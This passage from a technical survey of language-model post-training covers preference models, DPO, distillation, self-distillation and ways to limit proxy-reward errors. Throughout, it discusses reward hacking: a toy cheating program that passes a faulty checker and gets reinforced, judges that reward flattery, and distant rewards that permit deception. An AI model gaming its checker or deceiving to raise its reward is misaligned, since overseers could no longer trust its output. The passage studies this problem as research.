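Cycles also arise when language models judge. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, attribute cycles in models' choices to a mixture of consistent rankings. If they are right, a developer could estimate the rankings and decide which to follow, instead of training towards an equilibrium between them.

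### General preference models

A general preference model represents cycles by giving each response a position instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the score of one response against another is λ times the sine of the angle between them. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) credits this property with letting such models represent cycles. If X, Y and Z are 120 degrees apart and λ is 0.8, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability σ(0.69), or about two-thirds. No Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these probabilities.

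*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses three such circles, intended to capture different aspects of quality. GPRL samples eight responses to a prompt and scores each against the other seven on every circle. It rescales the scores so that each circle has the same spread, adds them up using learned weights and uses the totals as GRPO advantages. If one circle begins to account for too much of the variation, GPRL reduces that circle's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

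One experiment compared GPRL with five other methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO and the related method SimPO, neither of which uses a separate reward model, had length-adjusted win rates of 40.3% and 44.7% against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the same measure for the other methods, which used 8-billion-parameter reward or preference models. SPPO and GPO train the model in rounds, using preference scores that compare its responses with one another.

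| Method | Bradley–Terry reward model | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| GRPO | 41.9% | – |
| GPRL | – | 56.5% |

Replacing the reward model with a general preference model made SPPO and GPO slightly worse on this measure, so representing cyclic preferences cannot by itself explain GPRL's lead. The rescaling and the control of drift are more likely causes. Length also matters, since GPRL's answers were about 15% shorter than GRPO's. Without the length adjustment, GPRL won 48.3% of comparisons, the same as GPO with a smaller preference model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge, so these results are weak evidence about human preferences.

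### The gap between judging and generating

If DPO and reward training fit the same comparisons, the simpler method, DPO, should be enough. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that the two methods have the same optima when the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards, the best-fitting models are within reach, and optimisation is exact. A general argument against training a reward model is that neither the reward model nor samples from the language model add information about people's preferences beyond what is in the training data.

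In the paper's experiments, DPO nevertheless worked better with a reward model. The researchers compared ordinary DPO with an online version that used the same loss, settings and human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt and ranked them with the reward model. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair for DPO. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

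| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The difference came from applying a separate judge to fresh samples. Extra training does not explain it, because DPO and online DPO from the supervised model took the same number of gradient steps. The policy gradient does not explain it either, because online DPO doesn't use one.

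*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that judging is often simpler than generating. For example, noticing that a loop stops one item early is simpler than writing a whole program without that mistake. Neural networks tend to learn simpler functions from less data, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Fitting a reward model first therefore tends to find a simple rule, and the second stage is a search for a generator that follows it. Fitting the generator directly to the same number of comparisons requires searching a much larger set of possible models.

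Reward models much smaller than the language model picked out summaries about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging them is indeed simpler. The researchers also tested two tasks where they expected the gap to disappear:

- For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- In the other task, the score was word overlap with a human summary that the judge couldn't see, so judging well required knowing what the human had written. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

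Both results fit the hypothesis, but the word-overlap test has another possible explanation. A reward model that has to predict a hidden summary is probably inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model would not help, whatever makes reward models useful. The paper tested five other explanations and found evidence that none is complete, though each may still contribute.

### Imitation and the model's own errors

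During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but when it writes by itself, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any wrong ones. A demonstration of program C teaches the model to open with a lookup table and how to continue from there, but not how to continue if it opens with a loop instead. Even if a model departs from the demonstrated text at only 1% of tokens, 63% of its 100-token responses will contain a departure, and the model must then continue from a prefix that the demonstration did not cover.

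In robotics, the usual remedy is to let the learner make mistakes and practise recovering from them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* questions how far this applies to language models, which cannot delete a token after writing it. But they can still write a correction, and training on their own samples gives them a chance to learn when to do so.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, propose a way to train on the model's own samples using only demonstrations. Their method, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and feeds it both real and sampled completions. For each completion, it records the copy's internal activations at three depths as a long list of numbers, the features φ. Training then minimises

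‖ average features of the model's completions − average features of real completions ‖².

Usually the data contain only one real completion for each context. Using its features in place of the average adds a constant to the expected loss and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Differentiating gives a policy gradient in which each sampled completion has the reward

2 × (similarity to the real completion) − 2 × (average similarity to the other samples),

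where similarity is the dot product of the features. The first term rewards completions that resemble the real one, and the second discourages the model from producing the same thing every time.

If the features only identified which response the model gave, this would be the rule that Arabi and colleagues used for coin flips, with a demonstration in place of the known target probability. With richer features, a demonstration can also make similar responses more likely. After a demonstration of C, program B can become more likely if the features capture what the two correct programs have in common. D can also become more likely because, like C, it is a lookup table. The choice of features can therefore introduce errors, much as a proxy reward does.

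EBFT rescales the features so that a few strongly correlated directions don't dominate. It also samples short completions, eight tokens long in the main experiments, from many points in each real text, which lets it process them in parallel.

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and reward training, using Qwen2.5-1.5B for code and Llama-3.2-1B for translation. Answers to programming questions were rewarded for passing all unit tests, and translations were rewarded by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference. There was no checker for raw code. The table gives each method's best results. Accuracy is for the model's most probable answer, and cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts real solutions to programming questions, so lower is better.

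| Method | Programming questions: accuracy | Programming questions: pass@16 | Cross-entropy | Trained on raw code: accuracy | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 47.3% | 0.644 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 50.4% | 0.717 |
| Reward training | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | – | 0.697 |
| Reward training after supervised fine-tuning | 52.4% | 74.9% | 0.389 | – | 0.724 |
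| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 54.8% | 0.725 |
| EBFT after supervised fine-tuning | 53.4% | 75.6% | 0.190 | 53.6% | 0.734 |

EBFT clearly beat supervised fine-tuning on code and roughly matched reward training, without checking any programs. Reward training after supervised fine-tuning was slightly better for a single random sample, at 52.9% against 51.0%, and had the highest BLEU score, which was its training reward. EBFT and reward training differed most clearly in cross-entropy. Reward training made the model much worse at predicting real solutions, while EBFT improved it more than supervised fine-tuning did, even though supervised fine-tuning optimises cross-entropy directly. EBFT often includes a small supervised loss, but it beat supervised fine-tuning on cross-entropy even without one.

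EBFT also transferred better to programming languages absent from the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the programming questions lowered accuracy in those languages from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4%.

The reason for these gains is less clear. Jelassi and colleagues describe the feedback as semantic, but a feature network with random weights did only modestly worse, and a frozen 7-billion-parameter network did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The benefit may therefore come more from comparing the model's own samples with real text than from what the features represent.

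EBFT is slower per update than supervised fine-tuning. The experiments used only models of up to 7 billion parameters and short sampled completions, so they do not test long reasoning, where a good response may look very different from the demonstration. EBFT still weights its updates by a reward, but the goal now comes from the demonstrations, and the weight for a given completion changes as the model changes.

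### Rewards from the likelihood of a known answer

Many datasets contain a good final answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. A model can write the missing reasoning itself, and training can reward that reasoning according to the probability the model then gives the known answer. This method needs no checker, and the model does not have to write an answer during training.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on mathematics problems with short answers and on long answers that no program could check. The main choice is between the probability of the known answer and its logarithm. On average, rewarding the probability is the same as sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match. Long answers are so unlikely to match exactly that this reward provides almost no signal. If better reasoning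 raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the probability reward rises by less than 0.000001, while the logarithm rises by 6.9.

With short answers, all these rewards matched or slightly beat ordinary 0/1 rewards on the accuracy of the most probable answer, but only those based on log-probability also kept the model good at predicting the reference answers. With long answers, rewards based on the probability itself failed, and those based on log-probability did about as well as supervised fine-tuning.

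The length of the model's reasoning may explain this. Under the logarithmic reward, the reasoning became shorter at the start of training. It recovered on the mathematics problems but stayed very short for long answers, where the method largely turned into supervised fine-tuning. Penalties that preserved the reasoning made performance worse. The reasoning may have shortened because the logarithm severely penalizes occasional bad reasoning, a risk the model avoids by skipping the reasoning. For example, if one attempt gives the known answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.0001, the average log-probability is −4.7, the same as a steady probability of about 0.01.

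### Curated data as a safer alternative

Some safety researchers argue that developers should avoid RL for alignment and rely on supervised training with carefully chosen data. Their main concern is that RL finds and reinforces outputs that the scorer overrates. Supervised training only requires the examples in the dataset to be right, not a scorer that is accurate on everything the model might produce. In the toy case, training against a judge that overrated D raised D's probability from 5% to 88%. If 1% of the demonstrations were D, a well-fitted model would produce D about 1% of the time, and supervised training would not push that rate higher.

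One version of the proposal applies this to pretraining. Developers label good and bad behaviour throughout the text so that the model learns to recognise both, then have it generate only text with the "good" label. Its supporters accept that the result would be imperfect and suggest combining several models or runs that check one another. This would help less if the runs tended to make the same mistakes.

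Critics reply that the training method matters less than the information it uses. Filtering the toy model's samples with the faulty checker and running supervised training on those that pass would also raise D, from 5% to 12.5%. Demonstrations chosen because raters liked them could teach flattery, just as a reward model can.

Training on fixed data does not guarantee predictable behaviour either. DPO trains on a fixed dataset with a supervised loss, but it has still moved probability to sequences outside the data. Plain imitation is less prone to this failure, but it can generalise badly in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks*, supervised training on written examples led to wider misbehaviour.

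Another reply is that the danger depends on how much freedom a reward leaves the model. Rewarding only a distant result, such as a profitable company, lets the model use any method that works, including deception. EBFT also uses a policy gradient, but its reward keeps the model close to real completions. This also makes it less useful for finding a method that nobody has demonstrated.

The case for reward is strongest for tasks that people can't demonstrate well enough. AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, which it could not have learned from any collection of human games. Supporters of curated data answer that developers could train on a large set of attempts labeled good or bad. But that set has to include good attempts, and for a new kind of task, producing them may itself require trial and error with a score. If developers replaced RL with a more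 capable pretrained model, that model could pose its own risks.

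## Learning from a teacher's probabilities and from written feedback

Trial and error with a score is slow partly because each score carries little information. A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin flip, and it carries that much only if the model passes half the time. The toy model of the four programs passes 40% of the time, which gives an average of 0.97 bits per attempt. A model that passes once in a thousand attempts gets an average of 0.011 bits per attempt, even though each response may be thousands of tokens long. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score.

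Running a program often produces more feedback than a score. A crash comes with an error message and a line number, and a failed test comes with the input that caused it. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (January 2026), Hübotter and colleagues argue that current methods are limited mainly by reducing this feedback to one number, not by RL itself. A second model can also provide richer feedback by grading every token.

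### A grade for every token

In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes a response. A teacher, usually a stronger model, reads the response and computes how probable it would have made each possible next token at each position. Training minimises the average, over the student's responses, of

Σ KL( π(· | x, y<t) ‖ πT(· | x, y<t) ),

where the sum runs over the positions t, y<t is the text before position t, and πT is the teacher. This is the reverse KL divergence, applied token by token. Most implementations save memory by looking only at the token the student wrote. That token gets the advantage

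log πT(token) − log π(token),

which is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. The rest of the update is an ordinary policy gradient.

Suppose a teacher for the toy task opens with a loop or a lookup table equally often, makes the off-by-one error in 10% of its loops, and cheats in 1% of its lookup tables. The student's tokens then get these advantages:

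| Response | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A (loop, off by one) | −0.53 | −1.95 |
| B (loop, correct) | −0.53 | +1.12 |
| C (table, correct) | +1.20 | +0.40 |
| D (table, cheats) | +1.20 | −3.51 |

A single sample of A is enough to locate the error, whereas GRPO has to average over many. The teacher also penalises D, which passes the checker. A teacher can therefore supply information that the checker lacks, as long as the teacher itself rarely cheats.

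Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* that this common update is not the exact gradient of the loss. It scores each token only on its own mismatch with the teacher, so it does not penalize the opening loop for the off-by-one errors that tend to follow.

### A model that teaches itself

The strongest models have no stronger teacher to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues propose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the same model as student and teacher and gives the teacher extra information in its prompt.

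1. The model writes several attempts at a question.
2. The environment returns feedback on each attempt, such as a runtime error or a failed test. If another attempt in the group succeeded, SDPO adds it as a sample solution.
3. The same model rereads its attempt with the feedback in the prompt and recomputes the probability of every token. It writes no new text, so this step is cheap.
4. Each candidate token gets the advantage log π(token | question, feedback, text so far) − log π(token | question, text so far).
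5. The update moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function returning the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model processed the code again with this feedback, its probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range. The teacher works best as a slowly changing version of the student. When the researchers used the student's latest parameters directly for the teacher, training eventually diverged.

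On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generations. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. In somewhat shorter runs, SDPO scored 39.9% with only written feedback (error messages and test results), 42.6% with only sample solutions from successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. Written feedback alone therefore did not clearly improve on GRPO, and most of the gain required sample solutions too.

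Written feedback has a clearer advantage before the first success, when every attempt scores zero. Hübotter and colleagues tested problems that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving even once in 64 attempts. Updating the model on the feedback from each attempt gave the same chance of finding a solution as repeated sampling, with a third as many attempts. This is some evidence that error messages can help a model get past the base-model barrier.

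SDPO can also learn without written feedback by using only successful attempts from the same group. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, reached within five hours of training on science questions and tool use.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | Qwen3-8B: SDPO | Olmo3-7B: GRPO | Olmo3-7B: SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
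| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Overall, SDPO scored 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, but GRPO did better on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo3. Chemistry with Olmo3 accounts for about 70% of the total gain, and SDPO leads by an average of only about one point across the other nine comparisons. Both methods had the same pass or fail marks here, so the gain must come from SDPO's better use of the samples, since it can compare a failed attempt with a successful one token by token.

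The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback. SDPO's lead grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. SDPO does not correct the checker's mistakes either. In the toy case, D passes, so it gets no error message, and SDPO may even present it as the sample solution for a failed attempt.

### Feedback that changes only the attempts

A later test by another group did not reproduce SDPO's lead. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks. SDPO scored 38.8%, GRPO 39.6%, and their own method 46.3%.

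MulFeRL uses written feedback only when every attempt at a problem fails. A feedback provider summarises what went wrong and how to fix it, and the model tries again with this summary inside its reasoning. The feedback guides these new attempts, but which ones training reinforces still depends on the checker's results. If some pass, GRPO compares them with the others. If all pass, a loss similar to DPO's compares them with the failures from the previous round. If all fail, the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit, and a problem that never yields a success produces no update.

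*MulFeRL* cites a possible reason for SDPO's weaker result. A teacher that has already seen the feedback may express less doubt, and copying its probabilities may remove the doubt and self-correction that help a model with new problems. In the original experiments, SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. The size of MulFeRL's lead is uncertain because the feedback provider may contribute mathematical knowledge. Critique-GRPO, another method that uses written criticism, scored 42.8%.

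### How close the teacher should be

Huang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with SFT on responses the teacher wrote. Both train the student to match the teacher, but on-policy distillation has less noisy updates when the two models are close. If they are identical, every on-policy advantage is zero and the student doesn't change. SFT would still move the student towards whichever responses the teacher happened to write, and these updates cancel out only on average.

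When the teacher and student are far apart, the on-policy update can have higher variance than the SFT update. If the teacher assigns a total probability of ε to a set of responses that the student often produces, the variance of the on-policy update grows like log²(1/ε), while that of the SFT update stays bounded. For example, if the teacher gave program A a probability of one in a million, the toy student's samples of A would have a total advantage of −13.3.

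The experiments by Huang and colleagues fit this theory. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher | After SFT | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 50 steps of GRPO | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 200 steps of GRPO | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
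| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B, the same model after RL | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

Each row is a single run, so the small differences in the first three rows mean little, but the collapse in the last row is much too large to dismiss.

A teacher's test score is a poor predictor of whether it will improve the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-1.5B with two teachers. Training with JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, while training with R1-Distill-7B, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, produced no improvement. They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. Training with its own pre-RL checkpoint as the teacher returned it almost exactly to its pre-RL accuracy, and so did training with R1-Distill-7B,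 although that teacher scored higher than the student.

They argue that the larger R1-Distill model has little new to teach because the two models learned from similar data and give similar probabilities on the student's text. They conclude that a useful teacher must reason in a similar way to the student and have some ability the student has not yet learned. The failed teacher did give correct responses higher total grades than incorrect ones, and separated the two about as well as the successful teacher did. Its total grades were therefore informative, but the student did not learn from the token-level updates.

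Zhang and colleagues explain part of this failure. Suppose the teacher assigns 90% probability to a token and the student assigns it 0.1%. The student samples that token about once in a thousand times, and the token gets its large positive advantage of 6.8 only when it is sampled. The other 999 updates mostly penalise the tokens the student sampled instead, without indicating which token the teacher prefers.

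Tokens also interfere with one another because they share the model's parameters. When an update used a single position, the probability of the token there nearly always moved in the direction of its advantage, but in full training this happened only about half the time. In one batch from a badly matched teacher and student, the student's end-of-text marker had an advantage of −22.5 and accounted for about 32% of the influence that 200 sampled positions had on one another. Penalising that marker teaches the student not to stop, so its responses become long and repetitive while its agreement with the teacher stays high.

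SFT on the teacher's responses before distillation reduces these problems by bringing the student closer to the teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that this warm-up improved accuracy throughout distillation. Zhang and colleagues also switched to forward KL wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points on mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 points on code.

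### Text the teacher would not have written

Another drawback of grading the student's own text is that the teacher has to judge continuations of prefixes it would rarely have produced. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the teacher's unreliable guidance on such prefixes among the method's main causes of failure. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured the effect by letting a teacher finish the student's attempts. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. They used only attempts longer than 16,000 tokens, which probably include many that had gone wrong early, so the decline may be less steep in typical responses. *O²PD* (2026) found a similar decline on MATH500 with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

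*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) reports that after the student makes an error, the teacher's probabilities split between continuing the mistake and turning back. If the student has started to repeat itself, the teacher may predict more repetition and so no longer correct it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a run in which a capable student trained only on problems it was failing. Its divergence from the teacher fell, but so did its accuracy on other problems. A low distillation loss therefore does not guarantee better answers.

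Pass or fail marks can show which attempts to trust less. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher became much less able to finish a student's wrong attempt as the attempt grew longer. The method therefore trains on all of each successful attempt but only on the opening of each failed one.

### Branching for more coverage

A single response follows only one possible continuation at each decision, so the teacher never scores the others. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce BranchOPD, which picks up to three points in a response where the student is uncertain and the teacher's predictions differ from its own. The student generates two new continuations from each point, and the teacher scores every new token. Unlike tree-based credit methods, BranchOPD does not compare the branches' outcomes and needs no task reward.

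The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics sets for a Qwen3-4B-Base student trained with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The repair is an extra loss that teaches the student to stop after it gives its final answer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.7% |
| GRPO | 35.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 25.8% |
| On-policy distillation with repair | 38.9% |
| The same, with seven independent responses | 39.1% |
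| BranchOPD with random branch points | 40.1% |
| BranchOPD | 44.4% |

BranchOPD gains 18.55 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, about 13 from the repair and 5.43 from branching. The repair relies on hand-written rules about where a response should end, and without it on-policy distillation did much worse than GRPO. The gain from branching is still substantial, and more sampling alone does not explain it, because seven independent responses hardly helped.

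On the ALFWorld household tasks, BranchOPD raised the success rate from 49.3% to 56.5%, above the teacher's 51.8%. Its seven paths used 19% fewer generated tokens than seven separate attempts, though more than five times as many as a single attempt.

### Merging specialist teachers

In 2026, several developers adopted on-policy distillation as the last stage of post-training. Lambert traces the recipe to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it. Developers first give a model a general foundation with SFT, then train copies of it as specialists in different domains, and finally distil the specialists into one student. For each prompt, the student learns from the specialist in that prompt's domain.

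*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each goes through SFT and then GRPO, with data and rewards specific to its domain. The final model learns from all the specialists by minimising reverse KL on its own responses.

*Train4Merge* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash combines specialists trained with SFT and specialists trained with RL. To compare the two kinds, Huang, Huang and colleagues trained teachers from Qwen3.5-9B that had similar scores, then distilled each into a fresh copy of that model. The table shows scores in percent.

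| Domain | Starting model | SFT teacher | Its student | RL teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | 17.7 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Geometry | 79.7 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| Locating items on a screen | 65.2 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |

The RL teachers produced better students in all three domains, even where they scored lower than the SFT teachers. When one student learned from all three teachers, it averaged 60.0% with RL teachers and 59.0% with SFT teachers. Only the gap on phone tasks is large, at 15 more successes in 351 attempts when each student is measured at its best checkpoint. *Train4Merge* suggests that the RL teachers were easier to learn from because their parameters had moved less from the shared starting point. This explanation agrees with the theory about noise and with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL tends to keep a model near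 its starting point.

A student that matches its teacher on the training tasks may not acquire all of the teacher's abilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first tested this with a small model on artificial arithmetic problems. The student acquired 93–96% of the teacher's improvement over the starting model on problems of the length used in distillation, but only 76–86% on longer problems.

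Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary mathematics data. Students with RL-trained teachers reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks but fell 8.6 points below the starting model on harder competitions. The RL teachers had fallen 11.4 points, so the students inherited part of the loss. These figures probably overstate the general problem, because the team labeled benchmarks "out of distribution" partly because the RL teachers had declined on them. But a stronger outside teacher, Qwen3-32B, also left its students 3.0 points below the starting model on the harder set. Combining a capable teacher with broader data removed the loss.

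Separate skills did not combine reliably either. A student that learned coding from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another improved at both, but on coding tasks with long inputs it scored about the same as the starting model and below both teachers. Training one model on all the rewards together was no better at preserving old abilities. On the harder mathematics benchmarks, it lost 15.7 points, compared with 11.2 for merging by distillation.

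### Where the ability comes from

In these recipes, a teacher often acquires an ability through reward, and the final model learns it from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher has reached the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, it is the tilted distribution, and minimising the reverse KL to it is equivalent to maximising the reward objective that produced it, without needing a checker. Real teachers stop short of the optimum, but experiments also suggest that distillation transfers gains from RL. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that teachers with additional RL training improved their students much more than teachers from the student's own training pipeline. Distilling from a pre-RL checkpoint removed the gains from RL.

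Teachers can also learn from sources other than reward. The SFT teachers in *Train4Merge* learned from demonstrations, and their students still improved. Feedback from tests and human corrections can supply information that a pass or fail mark leaves out. But most of the evidence on merging concerns teachers that had already learned from reward. It shows that the final stage can work without a checker, but not whether the whole process can. A student can also pick up its teacher's mistakes. If training with a faulty checker led the teacher to write D, a student that matched the teacher's probabilities would write D just as often.

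## Keeping a proxy reward but limiting its errors

Developers who keep a proxy reward need to limit its errors, whether it trains a model directly or trains the model's teacher. Research on this problem uses "surrogate" in two senses. A surrogate reward is a proxy reward. A surrogate loss is the function that the optimiser differentiates in place of the stated objective. In the toy case of the four programs, a faulty surrogate reward scores the cheating program D too highly, and the surrogate loss determines how strongly a batch of scores changes the model.

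### Limits on distance from the reference model

A KL budget limits how far training can move the model but doesn't correct the scores. With the judge that scores A, B, C and D as 0, 1, 1 and 2, even the best budget gives only just over 50% correct programs. With D's score lowered to its true value of 0, training with β = 0.25 gives 97%. Finding the best budget also requires true labels, because the judge's average score keeps rising after correctness peaks. Aouad and colleagues proposed a law that ties the useful budget to the number of comparisons, but it can only suggest which budgets to try.

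KL also charges very little for rare but enormous errors, as Kwa and colleagues showed. A stricter penalty can use the chi-squared divergence,

Σ π(y)² / π0(y) − 1,

which is about 100 in both of the earlier examples with heavy-tailed errors, where the KL divergence was only about 0.01 or less. The drawback is that chi-squared penalises rare responses whether they are good or bad. Moya and colleagues cite *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) as another method that limits hacking by constraining the policy.

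No penalty of this kind can distinguish an accepted error from a correct response, because both leave the same training record. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based on the training record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct responses. The theorem covers KL penalties because they use only the model and the checker's results.

### Pessimism and ensembles

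Pessimism means lowering a response's score when the score is uncertain. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Suppose three reward models all give B and C a score of 1, but give D scores of 2, 1.7 and 0.5. Taking the lowest score for each program puts D below B and C, the correct programs. But if all three models overrate tidy code in the same way and give D a 2, its lowest score is also 2, and it still ranks above B and C.

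Moya and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues report that ensembles help against overoptimisation, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues report that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Pessimism can also reduce how much a model learns from an unusually good response, because judges may disagree about that too.

### Rubrics for the best responses

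As in the toy case, a proxy's mistakes matter most among the responses it scores highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate the effect for a simple case. The true quality of the reference model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy puts some of them in the wrong order but keeps the same spread of scores. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the trained model's average quality is

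∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du,

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with proxy score u, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, a perfect proxy gives an average quality of 0.90. A proxy that reverses the order of the worse half of responses also gives 0.90, to two decimal places. One that reverses the better half gives 0.60, not much above the reference model's 0.50.

To score excellent responses accurately, a developer needs examples of them, which the model in training rarely writes. Stronger models can supply these examples, but a reward model fitted to them may learn superficial features of the stronger models' style. Zhang and colleagues instead use the examples to write rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets.

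Their method scores a pool of responses with the current rubric and takes the top two. A language model then turns the differences between them into new or sharper criteria, and the cycle repeats. For one medical question, two strong answers tied until the method added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on increasingly refined rubrics. The table gives win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models.

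| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on great responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the comparisons, so that the two roles would not differ in taste. This makes the win rates weak evidence about human preferences. HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, is a more independent check. The score on it rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. The refined rubrics contain information from stronger models, so some of the gain resembles distillation.

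Refinement delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. In longer runs on health and finance, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while models trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late in training. Even those rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 47.9% of pairs of strong responses, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

### Which outputs to label

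Expert labels can correct a judge before training begins, but experts can examine only a few outputs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask in *How to post-train on a surrogate* which outputs experts should label. In their procedure, experts label some outputs, a developer revises the judge to fit the labels, and training then uses the revised judge.

Labeling ordinary samples from the reference model can leave the judge's error uncorrected. In the toy case, the probability that ten such samples don't include D is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When that happens, training at β = 0.25 gives 11% correct programs, compared with 97% if the score for D were corrected.

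**The bound on regret.** Let h be the true reward, r the revised judge's score, and ρ the distribution from which the labelled outputs come. The regret is the loss from training on r instead of h, measured by expected true reward minus β times KL. Dandapanthula and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so their β becomes 1/β in the convention used so far. Their main result is then

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) × coverage factor × recalibration error.

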